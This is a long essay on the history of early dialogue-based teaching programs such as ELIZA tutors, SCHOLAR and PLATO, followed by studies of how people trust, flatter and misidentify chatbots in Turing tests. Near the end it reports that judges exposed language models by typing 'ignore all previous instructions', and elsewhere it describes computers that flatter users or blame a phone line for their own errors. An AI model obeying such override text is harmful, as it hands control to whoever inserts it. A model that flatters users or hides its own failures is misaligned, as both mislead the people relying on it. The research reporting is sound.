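The script prints YOU ARE WRONG at label XX and YOU ARE RIGHT at label YY. The reassembly rule supplies the rest of each sentence. For "it is not a chair", the pattern splits the answer into "it is", "not", "a", "chair" and an empty fifth part, and the template (IT IS A 4) inserts the fourth part to produce the correction IT IS A CHAIR.

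The script checks the pattern with NOT first, because the looser pattern for CHAIR would also match "it is not a chair" and mark it right. But the NOT pattern allows only one word between "not" and "chair", so "it is not a wooden chair" would match only the looser pattern, and the student who typed it would read YOU ARE RIGHT. IT IS A CHAIR.

"The floor" gets a NO for a different reason from "a table". The script has a rule about tables but none about floors, and it prints NO after any answer without a keyword. It would print the same after "an armchair", the misspelling "chiar", or a complaint that the question was unclear. The student can't tell from this reply whether the answer was wrong or the program failed to recognize it.

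This does little harm in a guessing game, where the author can decide that only one object counts, but in physics a student can give a correct answer that the author did not foresee.

### The vector that became (4, 0, 0, 0)

In September 1969, Physics Today published *Computers in Physics Instruction*, a survey in which Schwarz, Kromhout and Edwards reprinted one of Taylor's tutoring dialogues and called it typical. The dialogue is about a 4-vector, a set of four numbers, one for time and three for space, that can describe the separation between two events, such as two flashes of light. Observers moving relative to each other measure different numbers for the same separation, and equations called the Lorentz transformations convert one observer's numbers into the other's.

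The problem was to show that for every 4-vector there is some observer who measures it in one of these forms:

(A, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, A) or (A, 0, 0, A)

The program suggested working through one example before trying a general proof. It asked whether the student wanted to choose the numbers or let the computer choose them. The student typed "you, please", and the program chose (5, 2, −2, 1). When it asked for a guess about the final form, the student picked the first.

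The program then asked how a 4-vector's components in one frame of reference are related to those in another. The student answered that the squared interval (the square of the time component minus the squares of the three space components) stays the same. This is one of the central facts of special relativity, but the program printed NOT PROGRAMMED, TRY ANOTHER ANSWER. The student tried "by the lorentz transformations", and the program accepted it.

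The rejected statement would have solved most of the example in one line. For the vector the program had chosen, the squared interval is

5² − (2² + (−2)² + 1²) = 25 − 9 = 16

Because this is positive, the vector must take the first form, and because A² must equal 16, A is 4 (−4 also satisfies this, but changing to another observer's frame does not reverse the sign of the time component here). So the student's guess was correct, and the program had just rejected the reason for it. The question did require each component separately, which the rule does not determine. A human tutor might also have wanted more, but would probably have told the student that the statement was true and useful.

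Next, the program asked which direction the new observer should move in. The student answered "in the direction of r", and the program replied that it could not yet interpret this. It then proposed a direction parallel to the spatial part of the vector so that they could continue. Physicists often write r for the spatial part, so the student may well have already given that answer.

From there the lesson went smoothly. The program told the student to rotate the axes until the new z-axis lay along the spatial part, whose length is √(2² + (−2)² + 1²) = 3. The student typed (5, 0, 0, 3), which the program marked right. It then asked for a speed at which one of the two remaining components would vanish, and the student gave 3/5 of the speed of light. The printed dialogue leaves out the final calculation, but it is short. At a speed of 0.6, the Lorentz transformation multiplies by 1/√(1 − 0.6²)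 = 1.25, so the two components become

time: 1.25 × (5 − 0.6 × 3) = 4

z: 1.25 × (3 − 0.6 × 5) = 0

The vector was now (4, 0, 0, 0). The program congratulated the student on the original guess and asked whether the student saw how to apply a similar procedure to any 4-vector. The student typed "yes", and the program did not check whether the student understood the procedure.

It would have been a good place to check, because the same steps don't work for every vector. If the program had chosen (3, 2, −2, 1), the rotation would have given (3, 0, 0, 3). Making either remaining component zero would require the observer to move at the speed of light, which is impossible. That vector already has the last of the three forms, but a student who had only memorized the steps might keep looking for a speed that would eliminate another component.

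Finally, the program offered to try another vector. The student typed "why not", meaning yes, but the program presumably took the word "not" as a refusal, and it thanked the student for cooperating and asked for comments. The student commented that the question about direction was hard to answer properly, and the program said goodbye.

The program marked four answers right in this dialogue, and all four were correct. It failed to recognize one true statement and another that was probably correct, but it did not call either one false. A student who believed its verdicts would not have learned any false physics from them, so that trust would not have been excessive. One published dialogue can't show how often the program made mistakes with other students.

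### Admitting failure and hiding it

DOCTOR would have responded to "in the direction of r" with a stock remark such as PLEASE GO ON, which the user might have taken as a sign of interest. Taylor's script displayed a message that the program could not yet interpret the answer, and the word "yet" reminded the student that people were still writing the lesson. Weizenbaum had argued for this kind of openness in 1967, writing that a useful program has to reveal its misunderstandings.

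A tutoring program has a stronger reason than a therapy program to show users when it has not understood them. If DOCTOR misreads a remark about someone's father, the conversation drifts, but if a tutor misreads a correct answer and prints NO, the student may give up a true belief. Printing NOT PROGRAMMED avoids this, because the student then knows that the fault may lie with the lesson.

But the person who wrote the script decided whether the program admitted that it had not understood. The same version of ELIZA ran WOOD, which printed NO after anything it did not recognize. Hayward also described how to make the program print THAT'S INTERESTING whatever the student typed, which is the simplest form of DOCTOR's method. When a script in his system had no better reply, it picked one of twelve ways of asking the student to reword the statement. Students could then at least tell that something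 had gone wrong, though they might think their wording was to blame.

A student whose answers the program kept rejecting could also get stuck on one question. To address this, Hayward let a script respond differently to each failure. For instance, it could ask the student to rephrase after the first, give a hint after the second, and supply the answer after the third. Taylor's script did something similar when it proposed a direction itself.

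### Hayward's attempt to give students control

In the thesis *Flexible discussion under student control in the ELIZA computer program*, Hayward (1967) illustrated his method with a tutorial on the train paradox, a standard puzzle in which observers on a train and beside the track disagree about whether two events happened at the same time.

In the manual, he explained that ELIZA made it easy to write conversations that followed a fixed line of argument. He considered such conversations undesirable because a lesson should adapt to what each student needs, wants and already knows. But an author who tried to write out every possible conversation would soon have too many. If a lesson has five steps and the student can leave each step in three ways, there are 3⁵ = 243 routes through it.

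Hayward therefore divided a subject into small units of three or four exchanges, each with its own script. A unit could lead to another unit, or call one partway through and then resume. The author had to write only the units and the links between them.

His example is another guessing game, in which the student has to guess a word that means "two". The student types "pair", and the program prints NO, THAT'S NOT IT. After the student also fails with "double", the program interrupts the game to ask for the third letter of the alphabet. The student types "c", the program returns to the game with the hint that the word begins with that letter, and the student gets "couple". "Pair" was also correct by a dictionary's definition, but the student had to find the word the author had in mind.

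A separate script, which Hayward called the control script, let students interrupt any unit with certain phrases:

- "I understand" skipped ahead to the next unit.
- "I do not understand" started a search for extra help.
- "Go back" restarted the current unit.
- "Quit" ended the session.

Students could also define abbreviations. After typing "when I say blt I mean bacon lettuce and tomato", a student could use "blt" for the rest of the conversation. The program printed that it understood, though it had only stored a substitution.

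These commands probably gave students more control than most lesson programs of the time did. Students could skip or repeat material, but they could not ask a question that the author had not foreseen. "I do not understand" helped only if the author had written something for that point. Otherwise the program told the student to try to answer anyway. An author could also switch the commands off for any part of a lesson.

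Hayward's manual also explains how to write discussions led by the computer. Each discussion's author listed its units in order, and the program went through them one by one. Hayward noted that authors usually named this list PATH, "since the computer determines the path of the conversation". He suggested offering students a choice between two or three such paths at the start.

The program accepted "I understand" without a test, so a student who wrongly thought he understood the train paradox could skip the explanation he needed most. Letting the program lead would have prevented this, provided the author had put the units in a sensible order.

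### What Taylor's students told him

Taylor reported on the tutoring in a 1967 conference paper, "The ELIZA Program: Conversational Tutorial", and in a 1968 article, "Automated Tutoring and Its Discontents". Schwarz and colleagues summarized his results from the article. The teaching was remedial, so at least some of the students had presumably struggled with the subject. The computer first interviewed each student, who then read selected texts, attempted exercises and discussed the exercises with the program.

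Taylor considered the experiment successful because the students he interviewed preferred this way of exploring the topic to lectures. But they showed "little inclination to accept leadership in their own studies" and felt that "the computer was in charge" of their learning.

The Physics Today summary does not say how many students took part, how Taylor chose them, what he asked in the interviews, or whether the students knew that he was responsible for the lessons. If he questioned them himself, some may have overstated their preference for the program to be polite about a system their teacher had worked hard on. Politeness is less likely to explain the complaint about leadership, since students trying to please him would have had little reason to say that his machine had taken over.

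The students' preference for the program is also hard to interpret because they got reading chosen for them, exercises, and a chance to go over their own work, none of which a lecture usually provides. They might have liked the same arrangement just as much with a graduate student at the other end of the teletype. The summary does not report whether they learned more.

The remark about who was in charge is more relevant to trust, as early evidence that students may let a teaching program determine what happens next even when offered some control. In the printed dialogue, the student answered "you, please" when invited to choose the vector, and all the questions about physics came from the program. This fits Taylor's report, but that answer is also sensible from someone who doesn't yet know which vectors make good examples.

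The students may also have described the lesson accurately. The program set the problem and the method, evaluated each answer and determined when to move on. In the relativity dialogue it even ended the session when the student wanted to continue. A student who concluded from this that the computer was in charge overlooked only that he was following a script written by Taylor and his colleagues, which is a different mistake from the one the ELIZA effect describes.

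Taylor could have tested how much the computer itself mattered by randomly assigning half his students to discuss the exercises with the program and half to exchange typed messages with a human tutor who asked the same questions. If both groups had let the tutor lead equally often, the most likely explanation would have been that students are used to teachers who lead. If the group using the program had done so more often, that would have suggested that students defer more to machines. A third group could have used the program with a reminder of the control commands after every question, to test whether students had mostly forgotten them.

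Even this experiment would have measured who led, not whether students believed the program. To test that, Taylor could have made the program mark a few correct answers wrong and counted how many students defended their answers, checked the book or gave in. The published dialogue includes no such test. The student did offer another answer without protest when the program turned down the statement about the squared interval, but the program had asked for another answer and had not called the statement wrong.

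Interviews were still a reasonable way to begin, because they can reveal reactions that nobody thought to measure. Taylor might never have learned from test scores that his students felt led by the computer. But what students say about control can differ from what they do at the keyboard. The MIT system could save both sides of a conversation on disk, so Taylor's group could easily have checked by counting how often each student typed "go back" or "I do not understand", and how often a student who was plainly lost simply answered the next question.

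## Other early teaching programs that held a dialogue

Taylor's relativity tutor was one of many early teaching programs. In their 1969 survey, Schwarz and colleagues listed 27 computer projects in physics teaching alone, two of which used ELIZA. Most were still in early testing, and more of the available descriptions were proposals than reports. Outside physics, teaching programs ranged from arithmetic drills to simulated patients. They also produced their replies in very different ways, which affected how far a student could reasonably believe those replies.

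### Lessons written in advance

The engineer Donald Bitzer started PLATO at the University of Illinois in 1960. Each PLATO lesson was a series of screens with questions and acceptable answers, and the program marked each reply OK or NO. A student who was stuck could press a help key to work through easier material before returning to the original question. By the late 1960s the university was planning for about 4,000 terminals and hoped they would cost 25 cents per student per hour.

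Evaluators of such lessons mostly measured examination results and attitudes. Kulik, Kulik and Cohen (1980), in *Effectiveness of Computer-based College Teaching*, combined 59 evaluations of computer-based teaching in general. They found small but statistically significant gains in achievement, and slightly better attitudes toward the teaching and the subject. A student can enjoy a lesson and still check its answers in a textbook, so attitude scores are weak evidence of reliance. No one seems to have published a count of how often PLATO's students disputed a NO.

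In 1965 John Swets and Wallace Feurzeig of BBN, where Cosell wrote his copy of ELIZA, described the Socratic System, which let the student ask most of the questions. In one lesson the student played a doctor with a difficult case. He chose from a list of permitted questions and statements to ask for findings, such as the patient's temperature, and eventually to propose a diagnosis. The lesson's author had attached conditions to the replies, so they depended on what the student had already asked. If he proposed appendicitis before asking for a physical examination, the program could reply that he did not yet have the evidence.

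The Socratic System could challenge a student's hasty conclusion, but students could type only what was on the list, so they could not argue if they thought the author had the medicine wrong. Whether students believed its criticisms is unknown. *Computer Systems for Teaching Complex Concepts* (Feurzeig, 1969) describes related work at BBN that the US Navy's research office paid for. The office also supported SCHOLAR, the company's next teaching program.

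### SCHOLAR's network of facts

Jaime Carbonell of BBN developed SCHOLAR around 1970 to review South American geography with students. He described it in the Office of Naval Research's *Naval Research Reviews* (1971), where he complained that a conventional lesson program "merely regurgitates" what its author has typed in. SCHOLAR instead had a network of facts, with an entry for each country, city or river and links to its properties. From the fact that Santiago is the capital of Chile, it could build a true-or-false, multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank question. It could also use that fact to answer a student's question, and students could interrupt with questions at any time.

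In a session that Carbonell published, a student asked SCHOLAR, "What is the principal religion in Uruguay?" The program first separated the punctuation from the words and looked for polite words such as "please". It then checked for words it had no entry for, and for a question word (here "what") or a blank, either of which marked the line as a question. Finally, it looked up the principal religion in the entry for Uruguay and printed THE PRINCIPAL RELIGION IN URUGUAY IS CATHOLICISM.

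Next the student typed "The principal religion in Peru is" and left a blank. SCHOLAR replied, "I'M AFRAID I CAN'T ANSWER THAT." It had an entry for Peru, since it had already given the country's population, capital, area and language, but presumably nobody had entered a religion.

SCHOLAR could also infer facts that nobody had entered. If the network placed Santiago in Chile and Chile in South America, the program could follow both links to infer that Santiago is in South America. Inferring that something is false is harder, since a fact may be missing only because nobody entered it. Researchers who later worked on SCHOLAR therefore distinguished closed sets, whose members are all in the network, from open sets, which may be incomplete. If the set of South American countries is closed, the program can safely answer that Moldavia is not one of them.

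When asked for the cities of Bolivia in the printed session, the student typed La Paz, Sucre, Bogota and Aconcagua. SCHOLAR correctly rejected Bogotá, which is in Colombia, and Aconcagua, which is a mountain in Argentina. It then printed that "the complete answer" also included Potosí, Cochabamba and Santa Cruz, but it left out Oruro, a larger city than Potosí.

Some of the stored numbers were wrong too. The areas below are in square miles.

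| Question | Student's figure | SCHOLAR's figure | SCHOLAR's verdict | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of Chile | 800,300 | 214,000 | incorrect | about 292,000 |
| Area of Brazil | 2,500,000 | 3,600,000 | wrong | about 3,290,000 |
| Area of Uruguay | 70,000 | 79,000 | about right | about 68,000 |
| Population of Brazil | 60 million | 70 million | approximately true | about 93 million in 1970 |

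SCHOLAR rejected the student's figure for the area of Brazil, which was 24 percent too low, but its own figure for the area of Chile was 27 percent too low. For Uruguay, the student's guess was closer to the truth than the figure SCHOLAR gave as exact. SCHOLAR's population figure for Brazil was about ten years out of date.

SCHOLAR could detect missing facts but not false ones. Reporting a gap in its data on Peru may even have made its figure for Chile easier to believe, since a program that reports one gap seems less likely to be wrong elsewhere. The student also could not ask for the basis of an answer. Carbonell wrote that SCHOLAR did not answer "how" and "why" questions, and that he knew of no program that handled them properly.

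SCHOLAR's fluent English was also a poor guide to what it could understand. It printed PLEASE INDICATE IF THE FOLLOWING STATEMENT IS CORRECT OR INCORRECT, but when the student asked it to "indicate" the rivers of Argentina, it replied that it did not understand the word. A timer also made it print AT LAST! after a slow answer.

Carbonell's article reports no trial with students, and the printed session may be a demonstration by someone at BBN. A later experiment with the program found that students learned significantly more geography with an interactive map display than with an ordinary map, labeled or unlabeled, but this result doesn't show whether they trusted the program.

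### SOPHIE and the faulty circuit

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton developed SOPHIE in the mid-1970s to teach people to find faults in electronic equipment. The program simulated a power supply with a hidden fault. The student typed requests for measurements in English until he thought he knew which part had failed.

SOPHIE checked a student's proposed fault by putting it into the simulated circuit, calculating what his earlier measurements would have been, and comparing them with his actual measurements. For example, a student might measure 0 volts at the output and blame a particular resistor. If the simulation gave 20 volts with that resistor broken, the resistor could not be the whole explanation, and the program could point to the measurement that contradicted his proposal.

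Unlike with PLATO, no author had to foresee the student's idea, and the student got a reason he could check himself. He still had to assume that the simulation behaved like a real power supply. As with the Socratic System, there is no known count of how often students questioned a verdict rather than accepting it.

### A physics course without a lecturer

Florida State University went further than any of these projects in handing a course over to a computer. It gave two groups of freshmen who were not studying science a complete one-term introductory physics course for credit. Schwarz and colleagues, who taught at Florida State or worked in its computer center, report that the course had no live instructors or class meetings. Students made appointments at the center and went through 29 lessons at their own pace.

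Physicists had recorded the lectures on tape, with film loops and movies to illustrate them. The computer quizzed each student on the assigned reading before it would start a lesson, asked questions after each lecture or film, and recorded the answers. A printout from April 1968 shows that 22 to 29 students answered each question. It lists unrecognized answers separately from wrong ones, so the staff could see where the program, rather than the student, had failed.

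On average, the students did at least as well on the same examinations as those in the ordinary lecture section. This is better evidence than Taylor's interviews, but the survey does not report how students ended up in each section. If the more independent students had chosen the computer, they might have done well with any method.

In interviews at the end of the course, most students said they liked it, especially the freedom to choose their hours and set their own pace. Several thought it best suited a student who was good at "digging things out for himself". They also stressed that capable people needed to be nearby to help with equipment trouble and physics questions. So these students accepted a machine as their examiner and timekeeper, but they did not want to depend on it when they were stuck. Nobody appears to have tested whether they would notice a mistake in its marking.

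### A tutor like Aristotle for every child

Patrick Suppes, a philosopher at Stanford, predicted in *The Uses of Computers in Education* (1966) that in a few more years millions of schoolchildren would have "the personal services of a tutor as well-informed and responsive as Aristotle". He had set up a laboratory for computer teaching at Stanford in 1963 with IBM's help, according to Pacific Standard's *The Intellectual Father of Personalized Education*.

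He argued that only the rich had ever been able to afford a personal tutor, but that a computer could store every pupil's record and use it to choose the next exercise.

In Suppes's main trial, a school near Stanford had eight teletypes, and each child used one for five to ten minutes a day to practice arithmetic that the teacher had already explained. A child who got more than 80 percent of the exercises right moved up a level the next day, and one who got fewer than 60 percent right moved down. In one six-day test, the success rate rose from 53 percent to over 90 percent, while the time the exercises took fell from 630 seconds to 279. Suppes reported no comparison group for this test, but he wrote that an unfinished comparison with classes that had no computer looked impressive.

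Suppes acknowledged that programs able to hold a real dialogue existed only as "elementary prototypes", because a program would have to understand a student's sentence to recognize exactly what the student was asking. Stanford's more advanced lessons had a command called TEACHER CALL, which summoned a human teacher when a child had tried every route through a topic and still fell short. Suppes's design therefore already included the helpers that Florida's students wanted.

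Others doubted that even the simpler programs were ready. Fortune's *Technology is knocking at the schoolhouse door* (1966) reported that the software for computer teaching did not yet exist and that nobody knew how to produce it. In 1969 Schwarz and colleagues endorsed a plea by Joseph Kanner, a critic of the field's publicity, for "a moratorium on promises not yet supported by facts".

Pupils had good reason to trust a drill program to mark simple sums, but few could have judged how far to trust a tutor that was supposed to know as much as Aristotle.

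### Papert: who programs whom

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, objected to the role that such lessons gave the child. In *Mindstorms* (1980) he wrote that in many schools "the computer is being used to program the child", and that he wanted the child to program the computer. He had helped create Logo, a programming language in which children typed commands such as FORWARD 100 to steer a small drawing robot called the turtle.

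In his *Logo Book Draft* (1970), Papert accepted that about 40 hours of drill on Stanford's reading program, spread over a year, let children who were a year behind make two years' progress. But he questioned whether children needed so much drill, and what they were actually doing during it. He imagined a child testing how long he could wait before the machine complained.

He was equally hard on a cleverer program he had imagined, an algebra tutor that worked out why a student had written the wrong equation. He thought it might help some students but was absurd as a model, because good teaching earlier on would have prevented the confusion. He did not rule out computer teachers, however. In *CAI problems and prospects* (1969), written for a conference session that Suppes chaired, Feurzeig and Papert expected computers to become artificial teachers eventually, if research on artificial intelligence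 made enough progress.

In Papert's alternative, children wrote their own programs, and he noticed that they were at first reluctant to test one once it had worked. Later they might declare a program a success because it reversed eight words out of ten. Eventually they became most interested in the failures, such as a program that turned CAT into TAC but left EAGLE as it was. A child at that stage has learned that a program can be right many times and then wrong, which would be useful to know when using someone else's. Papert did not spell out this connection to trust. He gave no figures, and he did not test whether the children's interest in failures carried over to programs that teach.

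Suppes answered the related complaint that teaching by computer is impersonal. In *Past, Present and Future Educational Technologies*, he pointed out that people in Plato's day had said the same of written records, which were uniform and could not adapt to the student. Writing is now widely accepted as useful in education. Schwarz and colleagues counted impersonality as an advantage, since students who feared ridicule in class would feel at ease with a machine, but they offered no data on this.

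Arthur Luehrmann (1972), in *Should the Computer Teach the Student, or Vice-Versa?*, drew the opposite lesson from the history of writing. He imagined a country that had just invented it, where experts wrote down the best teachers' lectures and cheaply trained readers read them aloud to students. The students got good lectures, but nobody thought to teach them to read. Luehrmann worked at Dartmouth College, where about 80 percent of freshmen learned to write their own programs after two one-hour lectures, so his alternative of teaching students to program was practical, at least for college students.

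Suppes's comparison shows that an early objection to a new medium can be mistaken. Luehrmann, however, accepted the medium and asked who would control it, a question the comparison does not address.

### Weizenbaum: which problem comes first

By 1976 Weizenbaum was arguing that people should keep some tasks from computers altogether. He thought both camps were wrong to start with the computer, which he called "a solution looking for a problem" in his 1985 interview with ben-Aaron. He said schools should first decide what education is for and which of their problems are most urgent, and only then ask whether a computer could help with any of them. He put mastery of the pupils' own language first, then history and literature, then mathematics and science.

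Suppes could fairly reply that he had started from the problem that one teacher cannot adapt to thirty pupils. The reading results that Papert accepted also suggest that a computer could help with Weizenbaum's own first priority. But Weizenbaum had anticipated this argument, saying that even if computers raised reading scores, people would still have to ask why Johnny can't read, and they might find that he comes to school hungry. He suspected that officials preferred buying computers to facing such facts.

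A school can serve breakfast and run a reading program, so this argument does not count against a program that works, though it is stronger when money is short. He objected to using "entire generations of schoolchildren as experimental subjects", not to research on computer teaching. He also thought most of what schools taught about computers was either wrong or could be learned in a few weeks.

Papert agreed with part of this. In *Computer Criticism vs. Technocentric Thinking* he complained of questions such as "does LOGO work?", which treat the machine as the cause of whatever happens around it. In 1970 he had already mocked the usual studies with a story about an engineer who hitched a 1/8-horsepower motor beside four strong stallions and, after a year of statistics, announced a significant difference. He would have expected adding a computer to an otherwise unchanged course to produce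 small gains like those Kulik and colleagues later found. But the story also makes Papert's own proposals hard to test, because a disappointing result can always be blamed on the rest of the course.

None of these men had measured what children believed about the machines that taught them, but Michael Roessler later studied this in a thesis on young students who used simple drill programs. The students saw the computers realistically and avoided treating them as human, but generally credited them with "exaggerated teaching powers". They also had strong emotional experiences while using them. If he was right, pupils can overrate a teaching machine without the confusion between people and programs that made ELIZA famous.

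## Later laboratory tests of how people treat conversational programs

Roessler's pupils reacted emotionally to their computers, although they did not think the computers were people. In the 1990s Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, and his colleagues studied this pattern in the laboratory. They tested whether rules about how people treat one another still held when a computer replaced one of the people.

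### The computer that asked about itself

Reeves and Nass (1996) gave the example of an author who phones a reader to ask how she likes his book. She will probably say it is fine, but she may be less kind if somebody else asks.

Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) ran two studies with 30 people each to see whether people are equally tactful with computers. One study used computers that communicated in text, and the other used computers that spoke. In the spoken version, the computer tutored each participant, gave a test, commented on the participant's performance and praised its own. Participants then answered the same 21 questions, in the same order, about how well the computer had done. A third answered on the same computer, a third on another computer across the room, and a third on paper.

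People who evaluated a computer on that same computer rated it more highly than the other two groups did, and their ratings varied less. Nass had chosen experienced computer users, who were unlikely to think a machine deserved politeness, and they firmly denied having been polite. A wish to please the researchers can't easily explain the difference, since it should have affected all three groups.

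If Nass was right, Taylor would have received franker comments on his relativity tutor on paper than when the program itself asked for them.

*Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviewed these and similar experiments and concluded that people "mindlessly apply social rules" to computers, meaning that they follow the rules out of habit, without asking whether they make sense. Nass and Moon also argued that anthropomorphism could not explain the results. Garfinkel had likewise thought that ELIZA's users needed no false belief about the program, but he described people working hard to make sense of its replies, whereas Nass and Moon described something closer to a reflex. Their case rests partly on what participants said about themselves, and some may have been embarrassed to admit that they had spared a computer's feelings.

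These ratings measured courtesy, which is not one of the five things people call trust. Someone who rates a program highly out of politeness may still not fully rely on it.

The groups were also small. With about ten people in each, the averages of two groups have to differ by roughly 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant, which is a large effect in psychology. Small studies that find a significant effect therefore tend to exaggerate its size. But the second study found the same pattern as the first, which makes a fluke less likely.

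*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) reports that more than two decades passed before anyone repeated the experiment directly. (CASA stands for "Computers Are Social Actors", the general theory that came out of Nass's work.) This replication found no politeness effect. The paper's explanation is that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. If so, robot tutors and chatbots designed around the theory might lose their appeal within a generation. But the original studies may have overestimated the effect, and one failed replication isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

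*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) expects the theory to hold for chatbots because they are newer than desktop computers and behave much more like people. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) is more cautious about extending the old results, because Nass's participants typically had a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, while a current chatbot can adapt to its user over months.

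### ELIZA against language models

Testing whether people take a program for a person is easier than testing whether they are polite to it, because each judgment is right or wrong. In 1979 a team that included Colby asked psychiatrists to tell a real paranoid patient from PARRY, his computer simulation of one. *Can Machines Talk?* (Shah, Warwick and colleagues, 2016) reports that the psychiatrists were right five times and wrong five times. That matches chance, but ten judgments are too few to show that the psychiatrists were guessing. Psychiatrists who could pick the patient 70 percent of the time would still get five or fewer right in about 15 percent of such tests.

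Shah and colleagues had more than 100 people, aged 13 to 64, talk with a web version of ELIZA and five later chatbots and score each for conversational ability. The later programs scored significantly higher. Ordinary users evidently noticed ELIZA's limits when they could compare it with other programs.

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, compared a copy of ELIZA running the DOCTOR script with large language models, the text-trained systems behind present chatbots. Volunteers on a public website chatted with one partner for up to five minutes and then decided whether it was a person. They judged ELIZA to be human in 22 percent of 171 games, compared with 20 percent for the best version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 50 percent for the best version of its successor, GPT-4. They judged real people to be human only 66 percent of the time, so they were also quick to suspect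 a machine. In a more controlled test, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, again found 22 percent for ELIZA and found 54 percent for GPT-4.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, then had each judge chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes and say which was the person. The judges were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They played 1,023 games. The researchers instructed some of the language models to play a "persona", an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which judges picked the program as the human.

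| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, even though it could write essays and solve physics problems and ELIZA could not.

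A judge who guesses at random which partner is human will pick ELIZA half the time. If all of ELIZA's 23 percent had come from guessing, 46 percent of the judges would have been guessing. The figure therefore does not mean that 23 percent of the judges found ELIZA convincing.

But some judges had reasons for choosing ELIZA as the human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the journal version of the study, quotes one who wrote "they were sarcastic" and another who wrote "I don't think AI would be so rude". In the 2023 test, some judges thought ELIZA was "too bad" to be a current AI model. It also lacked the wordiness and eager helpfulness that people expected from chatbots, and it made no factual errors because it stated hardly any facts.

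These judges mistook ELIZA for a person mostly because it did not sound like the modern AI they knew, not because they thought it understood. Weizenbaum's subjects in 1966 had never used a helpful chatbot to compare it with, so the modern percentages are a poor guide to how many of them it fooled.

The 2026 paper adds a longer test, in which 205 Prolific participants had to keep talking for the full 15 minutes. They picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 percent of its games, LLaMa-3.1 in 56 percent, and ELIZA in 17 percent of its 95 games. Weizenbaum had expected users to give up their belief once they had to make too many excuses for bad replies. The fall from 27 percent to 17 percent among Prolific participants fits that, but could easily be chance. In the five-minute games, judges who talked longer with ELIZA were less accurate. They could end those games early, so the most likely reason is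 that those who recognized ELIZA as a program stopped sooner.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), published in September, reports a Finnish test in which using a language that relatively few people speak did little to help judges identify the model. The researchers had predicted that local language and culture would expose it, but in 36 games judges reached 17 correct final verdicts and 16 wrong ones, and were undecided in three. The test did not include ELIZA, but it recorded judges' opinions repeatedly during each game, for a total of 178 times. Weizenbaum would have needed such a record to find when his subjects stopped believing they had a human partner.

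Judges relied on small talk in 61 percent of the five-minute games. They were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. Garfinkel had exposed LYRIC in much the same way. But few judges tried these tactics, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway.

### Human-like wording, praise and mistakes

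Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 185 of 254 games (73 percent) when it had persona instructions and in 50 of 141 (36 percent) when it did not. The instructions changed neither the model nor what it knew, so this is strong evidence that human-like wording makes people take a program for a person, but not that they would believe what it told them about physics.

Mistakes can make a program seem human too. In the 2023 test, Jones and Bergen varied how many spelling and grammar errors they told the models to make. Their best version of GPT-4, told to make some errors, passed for human half the time, while a version told to make only a few passed 35 percent of the time. In the later study, one judge picked a partner as the human "because they made an error". Judges who cited a partner's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate.

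So an error can make people more likely to mistake a program for a person even when it should make them rely on it less. A student may find a tutoring program friendlier if it writes "recieve", and can reasonably trust its physics as much as before. But a wrong formula should lower that trust, however friendly the program seems.

Nass's group also tested flattery. According to the communication textbook A First Look, computers arbitrarily praised some people for their problem-solving and criticized others. Users found the flattering computers more helpful and liked them better, even though the praise gave them no useful information about their work. Nass also reported that people responded to flattery as positively as to praise they knew to be sincere.

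This is closer to reliance than the politeness ratings are, because a user who thinks a program is helpful has some reason to follow its advice. But the users only rated the computer and did not have to act on anything it told them. Nass and Moon also reviewed an experiment in which viewers thought a "specialist" television set provided better content than a "generalist" one, again without having to act on what they saw. A label such as "physics tutor" might similarly lead students to believe a program for a reason unrelated to its accuracy.

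Politeness can also hide the cause of a failure. Nass described a telephone system that sometimes misheard its callers. People disliked it more when it blamed them than when it blamed something else, such as noise on the line, and the polite version also worked better. Blaming the line is more pleasant than plainly admitting failure, as Taylor's tutor did, but it misled callers about the cause if the line was clear.

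More recent papers on chatbots reach similar conclusions. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) reports that people judge polite systems more trustworthy, even when the politeness serves no social function. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* says that human-like cues can increase a chatbot's "social presence" and so influence how much users trust it. Both papers are summarizing earlier research on these points, and judging a system trustworthy is not the same as accepting a false answer from it.

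To find out whether warmth causes over-trust, an experimenter has to vary tone and accuracy separately. Suppose people accept 80 of 100 correct answers and 30 of 100 wrong ones from a plainly worded program. If they accept 45 of the wrong answers from a warm version and still accept 80 of the correct ones, warmth has made them worse at telling good answers from bad. If both numbers rise by 15, warmth has made them more accepting in general, and whether that harms them depends on how often the program is wrong. If it is right 95 percent of the time, they would accept about 14 more correct answers and less than one additional wrong answer, on average, for every 100 it gives. Experimenters can't distinguish these two cases from ratings of warmth or helpfulness.

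### Telling people what they are talking to

Nass's politeness experiments compared two computers and a sheet of paper. Because the experiments did not include a human tutor, they could show that people treat computers somewhat socially, but not that people treat computers as they treat other people.

In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz tested whether people converse differently when they believe they are talking to a program. Participants held a typed conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies. The researchers told some of them that their partner was a program and others that it was a person in the room next door. Those who believed they were talking to a person did much more to establish a relationship. Garfinkel's account of conversational obligations implies that both groups should have started out much alike. The result suggests that many of these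 obligations weaken once people know they are typing to a program.

Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found a similar difference in interviews. People deferred more to an interviewer they thought was human than to a computer, and tried harder to engage or appease that interviewer. The researchers wrote that the computer did not "merit equivalent social status".

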